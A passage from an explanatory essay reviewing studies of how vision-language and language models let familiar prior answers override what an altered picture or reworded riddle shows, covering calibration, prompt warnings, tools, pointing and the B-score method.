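- P(image wins) is the probability that the model prefers the picture's answer. The logit of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds.
- τ (tau) stands for the clarity of the picture. For blur it is 1 / (1 + σ²), where σ is the strength of the blur. For noise it is 1 / (1 + (σₙ/8)²), where σₙ is the strength of the noise. A clean picture has a τ of 1, so log τ is 0.
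- π (pi) is the strength of the prior. The researchers measured how far the prior's answer was ahead when the model had no picture, and subtracted the average across items.
- a and b are the weights of clarity and of the prior. The fit estimates them separately for each model.
- c is a constant. It sets the odds for a clean picture and a prior of average strength.

For LLaVA-1.5, a is 0.31 and b is 0.22. Suppose it chooses the picture's answer 73% of the time when the picture is clean and the prior is average. A blur with σ = 3 makes τ equal to 0.1 and reduces the log odds by about 0.71, which lowers the 73% to about 57%. A prior one unit stronger, without the blur, reduces the log odds by 0.22 and lowers the 73% to about 68%. Both together lower it to about 52%.

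The two effects add up, as blurring a picture lowers the log odds of a correct answer by the same amount whether the prior is weak or strong. Bayes' rule is also additive when written in logarithms, so the models behave a little like someone who weighs evidence against a prior. But Vankadaru and DuTell did not test whether the models give the evidence and the prior the right weights.

Clarity and the prior both reliably affected answers in ten of the eleven models. In the eleventh, Gemma-3, the effect of the prior was too uncertain to establish. The researchers also strengthened or weakened the prior directly in three models by adding text before the statement, and the answers shifted as predicted. Clarity also affected answers in three recent commercial models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

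A blurred picture and a strong prior make an override more likely, but they explain little about whether one will happen in a given case. When Vankadaru and DuTell used the equation to predict choices it had not been fitted to, clarity and the prior together explained only 3% to 10% of the deviance. Deviance measures how far the predicted probabilities are from what the model did, and explaining 0% would mean doing no better than predicting the same average rate for every picture. The rest of the variation comes from something else about the pictures, the questions or the models. Given one conflict where the model followed the picture and one where it didn't, the equation assigned the first a higher probability of following the picture only 60% to 71% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

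### Following the evidence through the model

Vankadaru and DuTell also tested which part of the picture matters. They edited the object that contradicts the prior, such as the eagle, and compared this with the same edit to the rest of the picture or to an area of equal size elsewhere. Blurring the object alone lowered the margin by 0.59 to 1.91, which cuts the odds on the picture's answer by a factor of about two to seven. Turning an equal area elsewhere grey changed the margin by at most 0.13. So the models' answers depended on the object itself, not just on the picture looking odd overall.

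Making the eagle easier to see didn't help, so poor sight is probably not the main problem. Enlarging the object by half failed to raise the margin in any of the three models tested. The researchers had predicted that sharpening the object or raising its contrast would produce more correct answers, but the prediction failed on all nine models they tried. On heavily blurred pictures, however, restoring only the object raised the picture's share of wins by 10 to 35 points. Evidently a model can fall back on its prior when the object is degraded, but making an already clear object clearer doesn't help.

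Eight of nine models did worse when the picture was cropped to the object. Vo and colleagues got large gains from removing backgrounds, but their task was quite different. A model needs to see only the stripes on a shoe to count them, whereas seeing the pirate helps it identify what is on the pirate's shoulder.

To trace the evidence inside a model, the researchers made a grey copy of each picture, which removes some of the evidence and so lowers the margin. They ran the model on the colour version but replaced some of its internal numbers with those from the grey version, one group of layers at a time. If this lowered the margin as much as showing the model the grey picture, the numbers replaced in those layers must have contained the missing evidence.

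In the early layers, the evidence was at the picture's positions. In the late layers, it was mostly at the last position, where the model produces its answer. Any model that answers from a picture has to move the evidence in some such way, so the interesting result is where the move happens. In all eleven models, the evidence moved between 53% and 74% of the way through the layers, and it moved at about the same depth when the picture and the prior agreed. A model therefore has no special route for pictures that contradict its expectations, and the override happens on the path it uses for every picture.

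The researchers looked for the attention heads that put the picture's answer into the last position. They chose the top twenty in each model using half of the conflicts and tested them on the other half. In seven of the eight designs, when they replaced each head's output with its average, 4% to 25% of the answers that had followed the picture switched to the prior's answer. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers switched at most 6.5%. In the eighth design, Gemma-3, this method found no heads that mattered much.

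The researchers also tested the opposite change, amplifying the heads by tripling how far each one's output departed from its average. This corrected only 12% to 33% of the cases in which the model had followed its prior. On a second set of pictures, built by Luo and colleagues, amplifying the chosen heads beat amplifying random ones in only five of nine models and made too many correct answers wrong.

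This asymmetry is hard to interpret. If the evidence always reached the last position and was narrowly outweighed there, amplifying the heads that bring it should have corrected more answers. In many cases the evidence may arrive too weakly for amplification to help, or other heads may carry it. Neither explanation requires the model to count five legs and then answer four.

Vankadaru and DuTell report mixed results. Of nineteen tests they specified in advance, two succeeded on every model, seven failed, seven gave different results for different models, and three could not be completed. They also tested three of the models on yes/no questions about ordinary photographs. The models lost 22 to 37 points of accuracy when the photograph contradicted the answer they gave without it, but editing the relevant object no longer had more effect than editing the rest of the picture. The prior on these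 questions was mostly a habit of answering "yes" or "no", and had little to do with knowledge of the object.

### Heads that carry the usual answer

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (June 2026), Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that supply the prior's answer. They used pictures of everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked two questions about each. For the strawberry, they asked what colour it was "here" (blue) and what colour a strawberry is "usually" (red).

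The five open models tested did well on the "here" question but struggled with the "usually" question. They answered the "usually" question correctly more than 90% of the time with an ordinary picture, but only 18% to 56% of the time with a wrongly coloured one, because they often reported the colour in the picture. This is the reverse of the error with the five-legged dog, since the models relied on the picture when the question was about the world.

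At least with colours, these models tended to mistake questions about things in general for questions about the picture. The suggestion that a model answers "four" because it takes a question about the picture to be about dogs in general assumes the opposite mistake.

To find the heads responsible, the researchers kept the picture the same and copied a head's output from the model's run on one question into its run on the other. Between 2.5% and 4.8% of the heads had an unusually strong effect. Most of these, 8 to 24 in each model, helped produce the answer the question called for. When the researchers switched this group off, 68% to 96% of the correct "usually" answers changed, typically from red to blue, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of the "here" answers changed.

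Lietzow and colleagues conclude that these models answer from the picture by default and need a small set of heads to answer from memory instead. If the same is true of leg counts, a model that answers "four" is actively supplying that number rather than falling back on it because it can't see the legs, which would favour the explanation that it overrides what it sees. But the researchers did not test this. They kept only the pictures on which a model had answered both questions correctly, so their results describe models that were using their priors when they should. It remains unknown whether switching off the same heads would make a model count five legs.

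The researchers acknowledge that their test may also have picked out heads that respond to the word "usually" as much as heads that choose between memory and sight. When they varied the picture and kept the question the same, they found an overlapping set of heads, but switching these off changed up to 40.6% of the "here" answers in one model. So answers from the picture are not always as secure as the main result suggests. All five models were small, with 3 to 10 billion parameters.

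### When the familiar answer wins

Vankadaru and DuTell give the best-supported conditions for an override, which is most likely when the picture is poor and the model's prior is strong. The picture's quality matters after the model has resized it. In three of their models, blurring the full-size picture had almost no effect, because shrinking it to the size the model accepts removed most of the blur. Asking the question without the picture is an easy way to estimate the strength of the prior in advance.

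A clear picture of a five-legged dog meets only the second condition, but meets it very well, because few facts about dogs are more certain than that they have four legs. This may be why the models in VLMBias gave the familiar answer so much more often than the models asked about pirates and parrots. But counting legs is also harder than recognising an eagle, and nobody has yet measured the margin between "four" and "five" on these pictures.

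Poor sight alone is still an unlikely explanation for the mistakes about animals. In the one model that researchers probed on this task, a simple probe could find the extra leg in the encoder's output, and writing a name above a picture made models less accurate without hiding any of the picture. Poor sight is a better explanation for the mistakes about car logos, which were small, and perhaps for those about the crowded game boards. The word "override" may also be misleading for the animals if it suggests that the model first counts five legs and then decides to say four. The probed model also failed to count a third of the plain rectangles, where it had nothing to override.

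## Whether the model is sure of its error and can be corrected

If a model wrongly says that a dog in a picture has four legs but puts its confidence at 50%, the user has a reason to look again, which they wouldn't have if the model had put its confidence at 98%. A person who only glimpsed the dog may also get the number wrong, but will often admit that they didn't see it well. An error is therefore easier to excuse when the model is unsure and the user knows it.

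An error also matters less if the user can correct it, for example by asking the model to look again, showing it examples or giving it tools. Researchers have tried all three on altered pictures, mostly with small gains.

### Steady, confident and wrong

Vo and colleagues ran VLMBias five times on o4-mini, the most accurate model they tested with reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, the most accurate without it. After each answer, they asked the model how confident it was.

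| | o4-mini | Sonnet 3.7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 19.54% | 16.23% | 17.89% |
| Questions with at least one correct answer in five | 30.16% | 22.93% | 26.55% |
| Agreement between runs | 90.82% | 94.75% | 92.79% |
| Self-reported confidence | 84.73% | 97.77% | 91.25% |

Agreement is the share of the five answers to a question that match the most common one, so four matching answers out of five count as 80%. The average of 92.79% means that the models nearly always repeated the same answer. People often check a doubtful answer by asking again, which would have misled them here. If each attempt had an independent 17.89% chance of being right, five attempts would produce at least one correct answer to 63% of the questions. The models did so for only 26.55%, and a user would still have had to pick out the correct answer.

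Self-reported confidence exceeded accuracy by 65 percentage points for o4-mini and by 82 for Sonnet 3.7, which was less accurate and more confident.

These models date from the first half of 2025, but even GPT-6.2 Astra gets a few questions in *Humanity's First Exam* wrong nearly every time. Asking it again would therefore seldom reveal those errors.

People can also be confidently wrong, as they are on the bat-and-ball problem. But Vo and colleagues did not report how sure the people in their study were, so we can't compare people's confidence with the models' on the same pictures.

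### When stated confidence works as a warning

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it answers 100 questions with 90% confidence in each answer. If about 90 of the answers are right, it is well calibrated. If only 18 are right, close to the VLMBias result, it is overconfident by 72 percentage points.

A model's confidence usually varies from answer to answer, so researchers group the answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the size of its group. They call this average the expected calibration error. If a model gives 50 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 right, and gives another 50 with 60% confidence and gets 20 right, the gaps are 0 and 20 percentage points, and the expected calibration error is 10 points.

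Calibration depends on which questions are in the set. Suppose a user shows a model 1,000 pictures of animals, ten of which have an extra leg, and asks how many legs each animal has. The model gives the usual number every time, with 99% confidence. It gets 990 right, so it is perfectly calibrated on the whole set, but it is also 99% confident in its ten wrong answers.

This complicates the finding about VLMBias, because the researchers measured confidence on pictures made to contradict the models' expectations. Any model that follows its expectations will look overconfident on such a set. They did not report how confident the models were about ordinary pictures, on which the models had made no mistakes. An average confidence of 91.25% might even be too low for the mix of pictures people normally upload.

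That defends the number, but it doesn't help someone with an odd picture. Confidence can warn of an error only if it is lower when the answer is wrong, and in at least one small model it hardly changes. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports that Qwen2-VL-2B, an open model with 2 billion parameters, stated a confidence between 0.87 and 0.90 regardless of its accuracy. The title contrasts this stated confidence with the model's internal confidence, which researchers usually measure from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers.

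Checking a model's internal probabilities also misses some errors. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examines the fifth of each model's answers that depended least on the picture. On HallusionBench, a test built around illusions and misleading expectations, 25% to 30% of these answers in most models were both wrong and given a higher probability than the model's median answer. On another test, the share was as low as 5% to 15%. A company that sent only low-probability answers to a human reviewer would miss these errors.

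Developers can train a model to state its confidence more accurately, but the model may learn only how often it is right on a certain kind of question. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-VL-4B, another open model, with a version trained using *VL-Calibration* (2026), a method that teaches a model to report separate confidence in what it sees and in how it reasons. Both versions write out their reasoning before answering. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" appeared in 22.5% of the original model's reasoning texts and 57.2% of the trained model's.

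The researchers cut each text off just before such a phrase and again at the end of the sentence, and asked for the model's confidence in the same answer at both points. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two scores differed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases for the original model and 49% for the trained one. Neither model's confidence fell consistently after it wrote that it might be wrong.

Yang and colleagues also hid parts of the reasoning from the model before asking how confident it was. Its confidence fell a little as they hid up to three quarters of the text, then rose again when they hid all of it. A larger version of the trained model appeared well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.081, but on average it was slightly more confident when it couldn't use its own reasoning. The questions came from mathematics and other visual reasoning tests, not altered animals. If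 the same holds for altered animals, a model could write several sentences of doubt about a fifth leg and still state a confidence of 90%.

A confident error can also come from misperceiving the picture rather than from a prior. *VL-Calibration* reviewed a sample of 1,000 answers by hand and found that misperception caused most of the high-confidence wrong answers. Only some of the rest came from the prior overriding the picture.

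### Instructions and warnings

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. Vo and colleagues tried one that began "Do not assume from prior knowledge" and told the model to answer only from what was visible. The average accuracy of their five models rose by 1.87 points, to 18.92%. In a separate test, they asked the models to double-check their answers, which raised average accuracy by 2.70 points, to 19.75%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 3.7 each gained about four points, while o4-mini gained only 0.36.

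A more detailed instruction did no better on animals. It told the models to locate each leg and count them one by one before giving a number. Accuracy went from 2.12% to 2.80%, and 93% of the answers were still the familiar number. Anyone who followed this instruction with a clear picture would get the right answer, so the models either skipped the steps or wrote them out without checking them against the picture.

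Alzahrani and colleagues warned their sixteen models that some images were digitally altered and told them to "Count only what you actually see." Average accuracy on the altered pictures rose by 4.3 points, to 53.8%, and the share of familiar answers fell by 4.8 points. People's answers barely changed, but they were already almost all correct. The warning had little effect on the models' answers about ordinary pictures, which matters because a developer might want to include it with every question without causing new errors on unaltered images.

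A warning also did little to help people on the bat-and-ball problem, so a weak response to a warning does not by itself distinguish a model from a person. But people can count a rabbit's ears correctly without being warned.

### Examples and a hint

Showing a model a few solved examples often helps it with an unfamiliar task. Vo and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and o4-mini a picture of a four-legged animal and one of a five-legged animal, each labelled with the correct number, before asking about another animal. In a second version, they added to the labels that someone had verified the number. In a third, they also hinted in the question that this animal had an unusual number of legs.

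| What the prompt added | GPT-4.1: correct | GPT-4.1: familiar | GPT-4.1: other | o4-mini: correct | o4-mini: familiar | o4-mini: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.52% | 79.67% | 10.81% | 0.18% | 97.25% | 2.57% |
| Two labelled examples | 25.27% | 70.70% | 4.03% | 1.84% | 80.51% | 17.65% |
| Examples with "verified" labels | 23.81% | 72.53% | 3.66% | 2.57% | 77.94% | 19.49% |
| "Verified" examples and the hint | 60.81% | 30.40% | 8.79% | 8.30% | 13.04% | 78.66% |

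The paper's main text says that examples do not help. This is nearly true of o4-mini, but two examples more than doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy, and the hint raised it to 60.81%. The appendix heading is more precise and mentions only o4-mini's failure. Some of o4-mini's replies questioned whether the examples' labels were right, even when the prompt described them as verified.

GPT-4.1's improvement is hard to interpret because the hint may have led it to count the legs, or only to guess a different number. The hint rules out the familiar answer, and one of the examples shows an animal with five legs. Of the 91 animals in the test, 68 are mammals with five legs, so a model that ignored the picture and always answered "five" would have scored about 75%. Giving the same hint with pictures of ordinary animals, where it would be false, would help to distinguish the two explanations, but the researchers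 don't report doing so.

The hint made o4-mini much less biased but barely more accurate. The familiar answer fell from 97.25% to 13.04% of its answers, but nearly four fifths were now other wrong numbers. If bias had been the model's only problem, it should have counted correctly once it stopped giving the familiar number, so "only bias" is a poor description of what went wrong. This fits the earlier experiment, in which removing the backgrounds exposed many ordinary miscounts.

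### Longer reasoning

People did better on these pictures when they had more time, and for reasoning models the rough equivalent of time is the text they write before answering. Vo and colleagues grouped the answers of o3, o4-mini and Grok-4 by the length of this text. As the reasoning got longer, accuracy rose to about 40% and then declined, while familiar answers became steadily rarer.

This is only a correlation. The models choose how much to write, and they may write most on the questions that are hardest for them, which would produce a decline even if the extra reasoning did no harm. The mix of subjects may also matter, since these models did much better at counting chess pieces than on the other counting tasks.

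For 36.1% of the questions, o3 wrote no reasoning. The researchers attribute this to overconfidence in the model's prior knowledge. This seems plausible, because a question about an animal's legs seems to need no thought.

Alzahrani and colleagues tested whether reasoning causes the improvement by switching it on and off in a small and a large model from each of two open families. Reasoning raised average accuracy on altered pictures by 3.8 points when the models chose from four options and by 4.6 when they wrote their own answers. Each figure comes from a single run with some randomness, so the results for individual models could easily change.

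More reasoning can also make results slightly worse. In *Benchmarking and Evaluating VLMs for Software Architecture Diagram Understanding* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash answered 72.85% of questions correctly at a low thinking level and 69.77% at a high one. The diagrams were not altered to contradict the model's expectations, and a three-point difference in one model is weak evidence. However, the researchers set the thinking level, so the lower score can't be explained by the model writing more about harder questions.

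### Tools and pointing

People who can't make out a detail in a photo enlarge it. The version of o4-mini in ChatGPT can do the same by running code that crops or magnifies the picture. When Vo and colleagues gave it the VLMBias questions, it used these tools on only 29.66% of them. Its overall accuracy was 25.08%, compared with 23.18% without tools on pictures of the same size, a gain of 1.9 points. (The paper also gives a gain of 4.83 points, but that comparison sets the largest pictures with tools against pictures of all three sizes without them.)

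o4-mini averaged 51.59% accuracy on the questions where it used tools. The model chose when to use them and may have chosen the questions on which they help, so we can't conclude that using them every time would double its score. Tools hardly helped with animals. The model used them on about 40% of the animal questions, and on those it was right 8.33% of the time and gave the familiar number 79% of the time. It got none of the other animal questions right.

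The model can still misread an enlarged picture. Pointing changes the task more, because the model has to give the position of each item it counts. For Moondream, the small model that did well on animals, the answer was the length of its list of positions. A prior could still affect where the model points, but it can't supply the number directly.

They also tested two versions of Molmo, an open model that can point but doesn't always do so. The three pointing models averaged 36.02% on VLMBias, about twice the 17.05% average of the five commercial models. When the Molmo models pointed on animal questions, the smaller got 82.78% right and the larger 90.11%, almost as many as people got right with two seconds to look.

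These figures have the same weakness as those for tools, since Molmo decided when to point. But the researchers asked about every picture in two ways, which gives a fairer comparison. The Molmo models pointed for 39% of the questions that began "How many" and for 63% of those worded as an instruction to count. Their accuracy was 29.49% with the first wording and 45.29% with the second. The change of wording changed the commercial models' accuracy by only 1.2 points, so pointing probably explains much of the Molmo models' gain.

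Pointing doesn't help with everything. Even when they pointed, the Molmo models got at most about a fifth of the logos and under 15% of the patterned grids right.

### PriVE-Bench and ready-made evidence

o4-mini so often left its tools unused that it might do better if somebody else did the cropping. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on eight other models in *Seeing What Is Actually There*. Their PriVE-Bench contains 1,469 altered pictures, each paired with an ordinary one. The researchers removed expected parts from objects, changed the number of parts, edited logos and monograms on clothing, and gave common objects unusual features. A fifth set contains brain scans that combine a tumour from one type of MRI image with surrounding tissue from another, and the model has to notice the mismatch.

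The researchers made the test hard by stating the usual fact in the prompt before asking about the picture, and by switching off reasoning where they could. GPT-5 got 78.3% of the ordinary pictures right and 46.7% of the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 4 got 70.7% and 46.6%. Both gave the familiar answer to about 51% of the questions on altered pictures.

Sun and colleagues then showed the models the ordinary and altered pictures together, without saying which was which, and asked them to compare the relevant feature.

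| Accuracy | GPT-5: ordinary | GPT-5: altered | GPT-5: both pictures | Sonnet 4: ordinary | Sonnet 4: altered | Sonnet 4: both pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing parts | 97.1% | 57.7% | 65.0% | 88.8% | 62.3% | 54.2% |
| Counting | 93.2% | 15.1% | 26.7% | 84.1% | 19.5% | 28.5% |
| Fashion | 67.8% | 44.3% | 54.8% | 55.5% | 42.6% | 42.3% |
| Common objects | 72.6% | 85.1% | 86.3% | 77.7% | 67.3% | 75.7% |
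| Brain scans | 60.8% | 31.5% | 39.9% | 47.6% | 41.5% | 36.1% |

The effect of expectations is clearest in counting, because both models did well on the ordinary pictures and very badly on the altered ones. The brain scans are much weaker evidence of it, since the models had trouble with ordinary scans too. GPT-5 did better on altered common objects than on ordinary ones, so the ordinary questions can't all have been easy.

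Having both pictures raised GPT-5's average accuracy by 7.8 points and Sonnet 4's by 0.7. Across all eight models, it raised counting accuracy by 12.1 points on average but lowered accuracy on missing parts by 17.4. The researchers suggest that seeing the complete object may strengthen the expectation that the part is there.

Vo and colleagues had tried a similar comparison with animals and got a worse result. They placed the ordinary and altered versions side by side and asked whether the two animals had the same number of legs. The right answer was always "no", but the five models gave it only 11.76% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. This may partly reflect a tendency to answer "yes", which Alzahrani and colleagues note in VLMs and which led them to leave out yes/no questions. The test included no pairs of animals with equal numbers of legs, which would have shown how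 strong this tendency was.

For the cropping test, Sun and colleagues prepared close-ups of the altered part in advance, so the model didn't have to decide whether to zoom in or where to look. The results should therefore show roughly how much enlargement can help. In one version the model saw a crop, and in another it saw the full picture with an enlarged panel beside it. GPT-5 gained 4.5 points from the crop and 4.2 from the panel, while Sonnet 4 gained 10.1 and 11.8. The six open models lost an average of 3.6 and 3.0 points, respectively.

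Close-ups helped most with common objects and brain scans. On counting questions, even the enlarged panel, which did better than the crop, lowered the eight models' average accuracy by 3.1 points. In InternVL3.5-38B, one of the open models, the crop reduced familiar answers by 2.8 points but reduced correct answers by 5.7 points, because more answers became unclear or irrelevant.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 came out in 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. But they show that a model can be shown an enlarged view of the relevant detail and still answer based on what it expects.

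### Whether a hint makes the error more excusable

Suppose a model says that a dog has four legs, then correctly says five once somebody mentions that the number is unusual. One could count this in the model's favour, because the mistake was shallow and a single sentence corrected it. We are usually patient with a colleague who misreads a figure but sees the mistake when asked to look again.

But the correction also takes away the best excuse, which is that the model couldn't tell. If it really counts five legs after the hint, the picture was clear enough and the model already had the ability to count them. That makes the error harder to forgive than one it couldn't have avoided, as when someone misreads small print because they left their glasses in their pocket.

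Whether it matters that a hint can correct the model depends largely on what the hint reveals. In VLMBias, the hint was that the animal had an unusual number of legs. A user who knows this has probably already looked at the legs and hardly needs the model. Someone who relies on the model because they can't see the picture, or have thousands of pictures to process, can't know when to give the hint. For them, an error that disappears only after a specific hint is as harmful as one that never disappears.

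A general warning is different because anyone can put it before every question. If one reliably removed the error, developers would have little excuse for leaving it out. The general instructions and warnings that researchers have tried recovered only about two to four percentage points, so most of the errors would remain even if every developer used them.

Developers could still use the excuse that Luu allows, that such faults are hard to fix. This excuse is fairly weak for animals' legs, because even a model as small as Moondream counted most of them correctly. It is more convincing for car logos and patterned grids, where training a model to point has so far helped much less.

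## Factual questions in text, where a familiar answer displaces the right one

With a picture, it is hard to rule out that a model couldn't make out the fifth leg. A text question removes most of that doubt, because the words that contradict the familiar answer are in the model's input. The main exception is questions about letters. Language models process text in tokens, which are often whole words, so they don't receive the spelling directly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. That failure resembles poor sight, but misreporting a plain sentence can't be excused that way.

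### The surgeon who is the boy's father

*Have you heard this one?*, a post from the social psychology society SPSP, recalls a riddle that puzzled American television audiences half a century ago. A father and son are in a car accident, and the father dies. At the hospital, the surgeon sees the son and says, "I can't operate, that boy is my son!" The surgeon is the boy's mother. People missed this because they expected surgeons to be men.

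In the Hacker News thread on the paper by Vo and colleagues, the user enragedcacti posted an altered version of the surgeon riddle. A boy is in a car crash, the surgeon says "I can't operate on this boy, I'm his father!", and the question is who the surgeon is to the boy. Enragedcacti reported that GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro all got variations of this wrong, giving the typical answer, "The surgeon is the boy's mother."

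The alteration removes every reason for answering "mother". In the original, the father is dead, so the surgeon has to be another parent, but in the new version nobody has died. The original surgeon says "my son", which either parent could say, while the new one says "I'm his father". The original also asks how an apparent contradiction is possible, whereas the new version contains no contradiction and asks for a fact stated one sentence earlier. The car crash, the surgeon and the refusal to operate remain, and they are apparently enough to bring back the old answer. This is a prior override involving a sentence instead of a picture. The models were misled by what they had learned about the riddle, as people who got the original wrong were misled by what they expected of surgeons.

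Another user replied that Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered correctly and identified the riddle as a variation on a classic. Both reports can be true, because a model can answer the same question differently on different tries.

Users also disagreed about whether developers were fixing the underlying problem or only individual examples. Jerf remembered early versions of ChatGPT answering that two pounds of feathers weigh the same as one pound of iron, and thought newer models were much better. Achierius attributed the improvement to retraining on a widely reported failure, and argued that patching riddles one at a time could never work because so many problems resemble others but have different answers.

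A well-known puzzle asks for 1,000 using eight 8s and only addition, and the solution is 888 + 88 + 8 + 8 + 8. In one of the thread's examples, Stevepike asked for exactly nine 8s instead. GPT-4.5 got this wrong, while a reasoning model correctly answered that it can't be done. A number leaves the same remainder when divided by 9 as the sum of its digits does. Nine 8s add up to 72, which is divisible by 9, so any total made by grouping and adding them is too, but 1,000 leaves a remainder of 1.

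### Altered puzzles under controlled conditions

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, with answers that differ from the originals'. The models they tested were nearly perfect on the originals. On the variants, OpenAI's o3 got 59.73% right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.39%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.36% and GPT-4o 29.53%.

O3, unlike GPT-4o, writes out its reasoning before it answers. It solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed and missed three that GPT-4o solved. They are different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is far larger than any gain from longer reasoning on altered pictures. Telling five small open models not to use outside knowledge or make assumptions also raised their accuracy, by between 4.7 and 10.1 points.

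Reasoning can also lead a model back to the familiar puzzle. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version of Fibonacci's rabbit-breeding problem in which the first pair is "permanently infertile". A model without reasoning concluded there would never be more rabbits. A reasoning model dismissed the literal meaning as trivial, concluded that the infertility must be temporary, and calculated the usual growing population.

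Some of the variants in *PHANTOM RECALL* had arguable answers. In one, the model has to explain how a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without getting any fur wet. The intended answer is that the dog is bald. The researchers rewrote 43 of the more open-ended variants to narrow the possible answers. The new version of the dog question was whether it was more likely that the river was frozen or that the dog was bald. A wrong answer to the open version is much weaker evidence of bias than the answer "mother" is.

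*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people on 30 riddles and on altered versions in which a few changed words make the plain answer correct. In one original, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, but one egg is still in the basket because the last person took the basket with the egg in it. In the altered version, only five people take an egg. Nine models answered all 60 questions ten times each, without extended reasoning. A hundred people answered six questions each, on paper and with no time limit.

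The researchers also measured how well each model had memorised the originals. They gave it the first 40% of each riddle and counted how often it continued nearly word for word.

| | Original riddles: correct | Altered riddles: correct | Originals recalled nearly word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
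| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| Average of the models | 84.9% | 50.7% | |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | |

The altered riddles were much easier than the originals for people, as expected with the trick removed, but harder for every model. In 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles, or about 45% of all their answers to them, the model answered as if there were a trick. The 45% isn't quite a bias rate, because a model could have invented a new trick instead of repeating the old one.

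The memory test links the errors more closely to the familiar answer. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. But remembering the original doesn't make the mistake inevitable. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled the same share of the originals, yet their scores on the altered riddles differed by more than 50 points.

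The grading was fairly generous, since the researchers accepted unintended answers that made logical sense. Even so, some questions are less obviously objective than one about how many eggs are left. For example, the official answer to "Has keys and can open locks. What am I?" is "a locksmith". A defender could say that it is reasonable to treat this as a trick question, because questions ending in "What am I?" are usually riddles.

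The human scores are also a less direct test of the excuse than they appear. People who look at a five-legged dog have the same prior as the model, because everyone knows that dogs have four legs, but most of these participants probably didn't know the riddles. They solved only half of the originals, and the researchers discarded the eight answers from people who reported having met the riddle before. A fairer comparison would be with people who know the surgeon riddle by heart, some of whom might well blurt out "the mother". The study shows that people read the question properly when they don't have the familiar answer in mind, but we don't know how many would do so when they have.

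The newest models in this study date from early 2026, and developers have since replaced them. *Humanity's First Exam*, which covers newer models, suggests that the problem has shrunk more in text than in images, but nobody has yet published scores for the leading models of late 2026 on either set of altered puzzles.

### TruthfulQA and the worry about larger models

The idea that models repeat familiar falsehoods is older than these tests. TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021, asks questions that many people get wrong because of a popular misconception, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The largest models of the time were generally the least truthful. Researchers call this pattern inverse scaling. A natural explanation was that larger models imitate their training text more closely, including its mistakes.

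These results came from older models that had learned to continue text and had received little or no training in how to answer questions. Kalai and colleagues note that several later training methods reduce such errors, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The questions have also been public for years, so a high score today might partly reflect memorized answers.

The misconceptions differ from the riddles in a way that matters for the excuse. "Mother" is the right answer to a different question, but the popular belief about watermelon seeds is always wrong. A model that repeats the belief is literally making a human mistake, because it learned the mistake from people.

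### B-score

For a riddle, we know the familiar answer in advance and can check for it. Often we don't. In *B-score*, Vo and colleagues proposed a way to detect a lean without knowing either the familiar answer or the right one. They ask a model the same question in 30 separate conversations, and then 30 times in a row in a single conversation, where it can see its earlier answers. For any answer *a*, the score is:

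B(a) = P<sub>single</sub>(a) − P<sub>multi</sub>(a)

- P<sub>single</sub>(a) is the share of the 30 separate conversations in which the model answers *a*.
- P<sub>multi</sub>(a) is the share of the 30 turns in the single conversation in which it answers *a*.

When asked for a random digit in separate conversations, GPT-4o gives 7 about 70% of the time, or 21 times in 30. In a single conversation, where it can see its earlier answers, it gives 7 about 10% of the time, or three times in 30. So B(7) is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, a large positive score. A digit that it never gives in separate conversations but gives three times in the single one scores 0 − 0.1 = −0.1, which means the model is biased against it. The shares in each setting add up to 1, so the ten scores always add up to 0, and a positive score for one digit means a negative score for at least one other.

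The digits in the single conversation aren't properly random either. Random digits wouldn't depend on earlier ones, but GPT-4o seems to even out its answers by choosing digits it hasn't used much. Still, the experiment shows that the model can produce the other digits, and that its preference for 7 depends on being asked in a new conversation each time.

The researchers compared the four kinds of question described earlier. In the table below, the middle columns show how often GPT-4o gave its favourite answer, and the last column shows the average B-score across eight models.

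| Kind of question | Favourite's share, separate conversations | Favourite's share, one conversation | Mean B-score, eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-choice | 0.77 | 0.29 | +0.41 |
| Subjective | 0.89 | 0.68 | +0.27 |
| Objective, hard | 0.68 | 0.39 | +0.15 |
| Objective, easy | High | Almost unchanged | +0.06 |

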